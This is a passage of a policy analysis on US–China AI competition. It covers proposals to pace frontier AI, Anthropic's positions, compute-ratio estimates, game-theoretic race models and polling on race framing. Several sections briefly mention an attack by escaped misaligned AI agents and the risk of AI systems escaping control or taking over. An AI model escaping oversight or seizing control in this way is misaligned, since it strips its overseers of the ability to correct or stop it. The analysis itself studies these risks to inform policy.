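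Time is the main constraint. The group thinks domestic pacing can gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Larsen and Dean (2026), from the same group, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They think that delay would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover.

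Parrack's version has no such time limit, because a lab that matches China's pace keeps its lead. But the lead would start to shrink if the lab went slower than China, so Chinese developers would in effect set the minimum speed.

### Anthropic's two uses for the lead

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used the American lead to argue for two different policies. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the good one, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the bad one, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind and spreading worldwide because they are cheaper.

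The paper's case rests largely on compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another estimate is that the United States would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Parrack concludes from a similar ratio that the United States can slow down, whereas Anthropic concluded that the country should extend its lead while it could.

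*2028* expects an ongoing contest and warns that calling it a "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, so it does not use race framing in the strict sense. It still treats the competition as urgent, calling 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and doubting that the chance will last. It also argues that a longer lead would help safety, because companies would feel less pressure to skip checks before release and governments would be less reluctant to regulate them. But its three areas of policy are tighter chip controls, action against distillation and exports of American AI, none of which would slow American development.

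Four months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet. These reasons changed his estimate of a shared catastrophic risk, while the comparison with China affected only how far he was willing to slow down.

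In Amodei's three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's condition that American slowing be "limited by the lead" over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead.

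Amodei also thought that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic had estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead, so a slowdown of a year or two would exceed the existing lead. It would fit within the lead of 12 to 24 months that *2028* set as a goal. This helps explain why Amodei kept asking for tight chip controls, which would produce the lead he proposed to use for safety work.

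In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He rejected a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, which is that being ahead gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but "also accelerates the field."

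Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies. Chip controls and action against distillation weaken its Chinese competitors, and a general slowdown would restrain American companies that are trying to overtake it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower progress. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but concluded that the industry should not regulate itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the offering. He also wrote that the bank supervisors Amodei took as a model are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Shultz objected that Amodei was presenting distillation, a commercial concern, as a threat to national security.

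Anthropic has given up some customers and slowed some of its work. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority owners based in China and other restricted regions, according to Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony for the company. It also delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks and began waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the news, so investors apparently did not expect this restraint to be expensive.

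A company with a financial stake can still be right, and Forethought and the AI Futures Project, which sell no AI models, also think the United States can slow down without too much risk. The conflict of interest matters most on questions the evidence doesn't settle. *2028* lists four fronts of competition and ranks the intelligence of models, which are Anthropic's main product, as the most important.

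### If China can copy the lead

China might catch up with American models without doing the research itself. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can distill American models, copy research secrets or steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American labs are not on track to protect themselves from a foreign government's spies and would probably need the US government's help.

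Fast developers also need good security, because China could steal a superhuman system that a company rushed to build but failed to guard. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might end up with a larger lead if it slowed research while improving security as fast as it could. This would work only if companies used the extra time to improve security. Parrack's plan has a further weakness. American companies would still sell access to their models, so Chinese companies could keep distilling them while the American frontier advanced more slowly.

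One good reason to count chips rather than models is that a data center can't be copied over the internet. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. *2028* cites criminal charges over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, a route that the Commerce Department has since moved to close. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, adds that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. A ratio that counts chips by their owners' country would therefore overstate the American advantage.

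### Does restraint require slowing China first?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) argues that Anthropic's position implies that the argument for restraint at home is also an argument for the strictest possible controls abroad. It reasons that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if it also slows China.

Rhodium compared two policies. Under the first, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies. Under the second, Washington enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws export licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip. The table gives American compute as a multiple of what Chinese firms can use.

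| | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027, strict enforcement raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute from about 6 to 12. By 2030, the ratio depends more on China's own factories. If they do well, strict enforcement leaves the United States with five times China's compute instead of three. Three of the four results for 2030 are well below the ninefold advantage Parrack relies on. At a ratio of 3, if China spent half its compute on research and four American labs each matched that amount, the United States would have only twice as much compute left for deployment as China.

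These figures do not show that controls must come before restraint. Even if Washington makes deals, the United States would have seven times China's compute in 2027, enough by Parrack's reasoning for American labs to slow down considerably. The figures do suggest that restraint will be riskier later if China learns to make enough chips. That is a reason to slow down soon rather than wait for a longer lead, unless Washington enforces its controls strictly and China's factories produce fewer chips than expected.

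The case for controls first is stronger if the few months' lead in models matters most. Rhodium thinks the dispute is about whether fully automated self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, plays down self-improvement and argues that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. Rhodium expects Washington to follow a muddled course between the two policies, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

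### China's place in a deal

The United States can slow its own companies without China's consent, but it probably needs that consent if a year of slower development is not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is likely to be necessary.

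But China may not want the agreement that American planners have in mind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) predicts that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A treaty that slowed both countries equally would do that by preserving the gap between them. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling China's AI progress to get a deal that binds both sides.

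Anthropic also expects talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage, but in the future it prefers, the American lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic would keep the advantage that Salib and Goldstein would bargain with, and Chinese negotiators would have little reason to accept Anthropic's approach.

A lead large enough to make restraint look safe to Washington could also frighten Beijing into acting before its chance passes. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed that American companies were close to AGI.

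Lifland would rather the United States begin with a concession by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This plan risks part of the American lead to find out what China wants, and it depends on Washington noticing in time that the talks have failed. Verification would matter in either case. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue on AI to prepare ways of checking compliance.

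### When is a lead large enough to spend?

People who oppose slowing down can accept every estimate of the American lead and still call it too small. In a *Washington Post* column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that during the Cold War, the United States could always catch up by building more missiles, but a country that falls behind in AI may never recover, because better AI builds better AI. He takes the point from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes AI-driven weapons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, likewise thinks that slowing down would help Beijing.

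Parrack's figures allow a rough check. If an American lab fell six months behind a Chinese one but did research 1.9 times as fast, it would gain 0.9 months on its competitor every month and catch up in a little under seven months. But the 1.9 figure assumes the two labs have equally good models. A lab that had fallen behind would have worse models doing its research, so it would take longer to catch up, and if self-improvement is strong enough, it might never do so. Thiessen and the defenders of pacing disagree mainly about whether a lab in that position could catch up, which can't be settled by counting chips.

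If Thiessen is right about self-improvement, the case for caution becomes stronger, because an AI system that improves too fast for a rival to catch up may also improve too fast for its owners to control. Some people who take that danger seriously still oppose giving up any lead. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* argued that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," since a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution. Taken strictly, this argument always favors extending the lead over using some of it to slow down.

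Amodei's proposal shows that someone who wanted a longer lead in May can decide in September to give up some of it. An attack by escaped AI agents did more to change his mind than any new measurement of China. Officials who want to use the lead as a guide would have to decide in advance how many months, or how much extra compute, is enough. Estimates of the lead in models range from four months to nine, so an official who never wants to slow down can always choose the lowest.

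## Does knowing a rival's position make a race more or less dangerous?

A government that measures its lead over a rival has to decide who should see the result. Sharing it could make a race safer if the country is far ahead and learns that it has time to test its systems, or more dangerous if the country learns that its rival is right behind. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, to work out when each effect is stronger.

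### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If it is 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

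A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ shows how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

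Armstrong and colleagues looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They found one for each of three conditions, with *n* teams:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / (*en*) | 1 − µ / (*en*) |
| Only its own capability | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
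| Every team's capability | Δ / *e* | 1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) |

Here *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second-best team. The formulas hold as long as µ is too small for any winner to reach complete safety.

When teams have no information, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering safety only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ / (*en*).

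When everyone knows everything, the leader has to consider what the runner-up would do. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up must work at a safety below *s* − Δ, so its payoff from winning would be less than *s* − Δ. If it accepts second place, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore accepts second place if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader sets its safety at that level.

### A large lead and a small one

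The table gives the chance of disaster for two pairs of capabilities in a race between two teams, A and B, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1.

| Capabilities of A and B | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

In the first pair, A knows it is 0.7 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.7, which gives it a score of 0.2. B could match that score only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. If A chose 0.8 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.1. B would accept the risk of disaster, because at this level of enmity it considers A's success no better. In the second pair, A's lead is only 0.1, so it can't choose a safety level above 0.1 without giving B a chance to win.

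Information thus makes the lopsided race safer and the close race more dangerous. The average effect depends on how often races are close and how hostile the teams are. For two teams, the averages over all possible capabilities are:

| µ | Enmity | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
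| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases the more the teams know about each other and themselves. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But when µ = 1 and enmity is 0.5, telling both teams the gap lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent. They acknowledge this kind of exception for races with low enmity and a small µ.

The usual pattern comes from a difference in when the winner takes risks. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. If they know every team's capability, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. As µ grows, the chance that two teams are both weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

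The result about complete ignorance has little practical use today. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to that condition, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies can now compare their models on public tests. A government deciding whether to publish an assessment is choosing roughly between the last two columns, where information can help or harm.

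### Adding luck

The team with the highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where exp is the exponential function. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. If *m* is 10, it wins 73 percent of the time, and if *m* is 50, 99 percent. The older model is the limit in which *m* is infinite.

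Greater decisiveness (a higher *m*) usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small gain from cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. It can also reverse the effect of information. In a calculation with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both capabilities made the race safer than private knowledge when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. At *m* = 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

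Luck matters most to states that know they are evenly matched. They have the strongest reason to cut corners when luck plays little part in who wins, but that reason weakens quickly as luck plays a larger part. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly to this change. The weak ones suspect that they are behind but keep taking risks, and some of them win. Publishing the gap in capability would show a state that is hopelessly behind that it has nothing to gain from those risks.

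Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as researchers learn which steps remain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Manhattan Project later spent 0.4 percent of American GDP. The United States had also entered the war by then, so greater certainty is only one possible reason for the haste.

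Their historical examples about information fit the model less closely. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit in about four months, as the model predicts when rivals are close and know each other's positions. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. They cite the missile race of the late 1950s as a case where a large gap stayed private. But the US Air Force believed Soviet boasts and wrongly thought it was far behind, while states in the model know how likely each gap is.

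A large lead may also fail to deter a bitter rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A leader that relies on its lead to discourage a challenge therefore needs to know how much the laggard fears defeat.

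To frame AI as a race is to claim that the fastest side wins and that second place would be a catastrophe, which means that decisiveness and enmity are both high. If officials on both sides believe this, a published assessment showing a narrow gap will make them less careful than it would if they expected a long competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise risk for this reason. They gave the example of excitement about large language models in 2023, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress since then has weakened this example and made it harder to dismiss claims of high decisiveness as hype.

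### When disaster is worse than losing

In both models, a team with maximum enmity considers a disaster no worse than defeat. But a shared catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful AI, could be far worse than coming second. If the payoffs included that possibility, a country might prefer not to race at all.

The usual argument for racing describes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement not to race is fragile because each side gains by breaking it. In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will.

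Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, separate the two games with one inequality. Each of two countries develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated rate. The first to get it receives *A* and the other *B*, and both pay a shared cost *c* if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with a probability of *x*, which is less than a half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

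(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 2. If the shared cost is 1, each country gains by accelerating. If it is 3, neither does as long as the other holds back.

However large *c* is, a race remains stable once it has begun, because the model by Abraham and colleagues applies all of *c* as soon as one country accelerates. The second country then adds no danger by joining in. This assumption suits a risk that depends on whichever system comes first, but is less suitable if a second reckless project could cause its own accident. Even that extra danger can make states less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, states take fewer precautions, because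 each benefits less from its own care.

For cooperation to last, normal development also has to benefit the countries while it continues. In a second version of the model, the countries invest round after round until AGI arrives, and each can punish cheating by accelerating permanently. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the countries expect to benefit from working together for many more rounds. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI approaches. In the models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by contrast, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do new "wonder weapons" and the option of attacking first, while shared risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

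How likely must a disaster be before the dilemma changes? *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares building alone with a mutual pause worth 0. Building alone stops being attractive when the probability of disaster exceeds

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of disaster)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. Two people who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore disagree about which game they are in because one values winning more.

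### From one dilemma to the other

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs a supporter of racing might accept, then change the payoffs one at a time until the game becomes a trust dilemma. They ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, not their size.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
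|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the danger | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of a mutual race, which take up much of the paper, make such a race worse for both sides, but the prisoner's dilemma remains because each side would still gain by racing while the other held back. Doubts about whether the winner would dominate remove that gain. Even then, racing is never the worse choice, because it leaves a side as well off as holding back would if the rival holds back, and better off if the rival races.

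The trust dilemma appears only in the last row, which assumes that mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone and succeeding, partly because governments would cooperate on safety. Someone who doubts that such cooperation is possible can reject this assumption and still accept everything before it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have relied less on the assumption by also subtracting the risk of losing control from the payoff for racing alone, as Abraham and colleagues do.

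In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that a rival would then have reason to attack a country's AI project before it succeeded. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end American democracy. A country would have to overcome all three dangers to benefit from winning.

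In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint gives each country 10 and a mutual race gives each 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that holds back gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so a country should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This supports their claim that verification can be useful without being close to perfect. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be more than 50 percent. The conclusion that little trust is enough therefore depends on the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman chose as an illustration and did not measure.

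They also give an example in which a rational government races. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligent AI if they build it. They see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will build it, even though it might kill everyone. If better intelligence lowered their 20 percent estimate to 5 percent, they would stop. Assessing a rival's intentions can therefore matter more than measuring its lead.

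### Who pauses when the gap is known

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to pause or race, where the gap between them is known and a disaster can be worse than defeat. Pausing is completely safe. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's position in the contest, but brings a 15 percent risk of losing control if that country wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both countries lose *C*, which can be much greater than 1.

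If its rival is pausing, a country pauses too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1

and it pauses even if its rival is racing when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × *P* − 1

*P* is the probability that the rival would win if both paused, so a country that expects to lose needs a greater fear of disaster to hold back. The number σ measures luck and is the inverse of decisiveness. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these outcomes:

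| | Equal rivals | One leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A known lead removes the problem of trust, because a leader that fears a disaster enough will pause whatever its rival does. But it also gives the laggard a reason to exploit the pause. Equal rivals who trust each other can both pause once *C* reaches 1.6, while a laggard that is 0.2 behind will join a pause only when *C* reaches 3.6.

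Here, the outcome is better when the leader pauses alone, the case opponents of pacing fear, than when both sides race. The leader still wins about 62 percent of the time, and the risk of losing control falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent because only a win by the laggard is dangerous. This advantage no longer holds if the leader's lead is smaller than what the laggard gains by racing, or if a losing project can also cause a disaster.

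Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger role. If σ doubles to 0.2, equal rivals can both pause once *C* reaches about 0.8, and when *C* is above 2.2 they pause without needing trust. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one country always gets superintelligent AI, so σ measures uncertainty about who wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether such AI is possible. Because one country still gets the AI, their "moratorium" is closer to pacing than to a ban.

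They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and government actions from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows concern, but not how much advantage a government would give up to avoid the danger. They also conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier. They don't test this in their model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would depend on decisiveness.

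### What a government should publish

None of these models exactly matches a secret net assessment, which informs only one government about the gap and leaves the other to guess. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both give the two sides the same kind of knowledge, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the choice to disclose or spy for later research. Their results are still a rough guide to what happens when an assessment becomes public and both sides believe it.

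If a government published its lead only when it was large, a rival could quickly work out what silence meant. If Washington reported its lead every year and then stopped, officials in Beijing would conclude that the gap had narrowed. A government therefore has to publish its lead whether it is large or small, or publish nothing and accept that a weak rival may gamble. False figures can also backfire, as Soviet boasts about missiles did.

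Information about danger is more consistently useful than information about the gap between rivals. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a shared belief that *c* is high turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Test results showing that AI systems escape control could therefore help even in a close race. A country gains little from keeping such results secret, because whether it holds back depends partly on what its rival believes.

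Evidence that a rival is keeping an agreement helps in a trust dilemma, but the inspections that provide it can expose military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman cite their work but think a superintelligence project would largely avoid the problem, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can already detect. However, it is hard to tell from satellite images whether a data center is serving customers or training a more capable model, and pacing proposals would limit such training.

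An assessment can also describe a comfortable lead or a close race depending on what it measures, because the American lead is several-fold in compute but only months in AI models. If officials publish the gap in AI models and add that the winner will take everything, they combine a small lead with high decisiveness and high enmity, the conditions under which the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes almost no precautions.

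## Does race language change what people and officials choose?

The models of AI races start from what each side believes about the other, and critics of race framing say language shapes those beliefs. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly on the public and rarely on the officials who set policy.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change a policy choice concerns crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave students a short report on crime in a fictional city. One version called crime a beast and the other called it a virus, with the same statistics in both. Of the students who read the virus version, 56 percent wanted more enforcement and 44 percent wanted social reforms, according to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast*. Readers of the beast version were about 20 percent more likely to suggest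 enforcement, a bigger difference than the one between political parties, according to *Study shows how metaphors shape the debate about crime fighting* (2011), a Stanford University press release. Asked which words had influenced them most, only 3 percent of the students pointed to the metaphor.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning*, ran four follow-up experiments. They added a version without a metaphor, removed other figurative language that might have strengthened the metaphor's effect, and in two experiments asked for people's preferences before they read anything. They found no effect of the metaphor. People favored enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. The original team later repeated its work and found an effect again, so the dispute is unresolved. But an effect that depends this much on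 the experiment's design is probably not large.

If the alternative explanation that Steen and colleagues offer holds for AI, reading about China's AI program makes people want to go faster whatever words describe it, and a careful assessment could have the same effect as a slogan.

The word "race" may not be especially alarming. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, compared articles about a "war" against climate change, a "race" against it, and the "issue" of climate change. The experiment had 3,000 American participants, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and readers of the "issue" version tended to fall in between. But a race against climate change involves no rival country, and critics of AI race framing worry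 about fear of a rival.

### Messages about an arms race with China

The closest test that uses AI dates from 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a research center on AI policy, describes a survey experiment in which all respondents first read that leading analysts believed a US-China arms race in AI was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
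- A second article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI even if that worsened the arms race, and the other was to cooperate with China even if that meant losing some American advantages.

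The nationalist article did little to change either answer. The Musk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The Hawking article had no clear effect, although it contained the same warning about war. The researchers tested three articles on two policies, which gave them six chances to find an effect, so the one they found needs to be repeated.

The weak effect of the nationalist article does little to support defenders of competitive framing, because even the people who read no article had just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a call to stay ahead to race framing, and didn't compare race framing with a neutral description.

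The answers cast doubt on the idea that competition makes cooperation look naive, at least to the public. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both policies, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Those who read the Musk article were more likely to think the country had to choose between the two.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans and found that one-sided, positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for AI regulation. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people a message about a race with China and then measured their support for faster AI development or weaker safety rules.

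### News of a rival's weapons

Research on weapons comes closer to testing the effect of race language. *AI on the Battlefield* reports an experiment within a 2025 survey of 2,500 Americans. People who learned that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of such weapons. News that allies were developing them also increased support, which fear of an enemy can't easily explain. Perhaps people find a weapon more acceptable once other countries have it. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

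Two polls seven years apart found that support for military AI rose by similar amounts when people were asked to suppose that other countries or adversaries were developing it. In 2018, Brookings found that 30 percent of adult internet users wanted AI developed for warfare, and 45 percent did if adversaries were already developing it. In 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 percent supported American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53 percent supported it and 32 percent opposed it.

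These polls changed the facts people had to consider as well as the language, so they don't show that calling the situation a race has any further effect. Someone who opposes a weapon can reasonably want it as a deterrent once an enemy has it. The results suggest that a claim about what a rival has built can change opinions, and that an exaggerated claim might do so as well as a true one.

People may also accept costs for the sake of a technological rivalry. Singer (2024), studying Taiwan and its semiconductor industry in *Public Opinion and National Security*, found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced competition from an adversary. However, paying more to protect an industry is different from accepting a greater risk of disaster.

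Warnings about AI's dangers might not make people more cautious about its military use. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Hawkish people were more supportive of military AI, and so were people who saw greater risks in AI. The researchers suggest that some in the second group may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. The survey measured existing attitudes and did not test whether a message could change them.

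### Polls on speed and safety

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in return for safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. Among Republicans, 79 percent wanted to keep the rules. In the same survey, 85 percent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, and 79 percent thought it important for the United States to be ahead. Most respondents therefore saw AI as a global competition and still wanted the government to keep its rules.

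Other pollsters have worded the choice differently. The advocacy group Demand Progress asked about government oversight in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters that mentioned China. Another advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Source | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
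|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for safety and data security | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Demand Progress | More government oversight | Faster progress | 54% to 23% |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | Focus on safety review | Focus on the opportunities of AI | 69% to 19% |

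Support for caution was about as high in the poll that mentioned China as in Gallup's, while it was much lower in the poll that mentioned government oversight. The comparison is rough because the polls used different samples, but distrust of government may weaken support for safety rules more than fear of China does.

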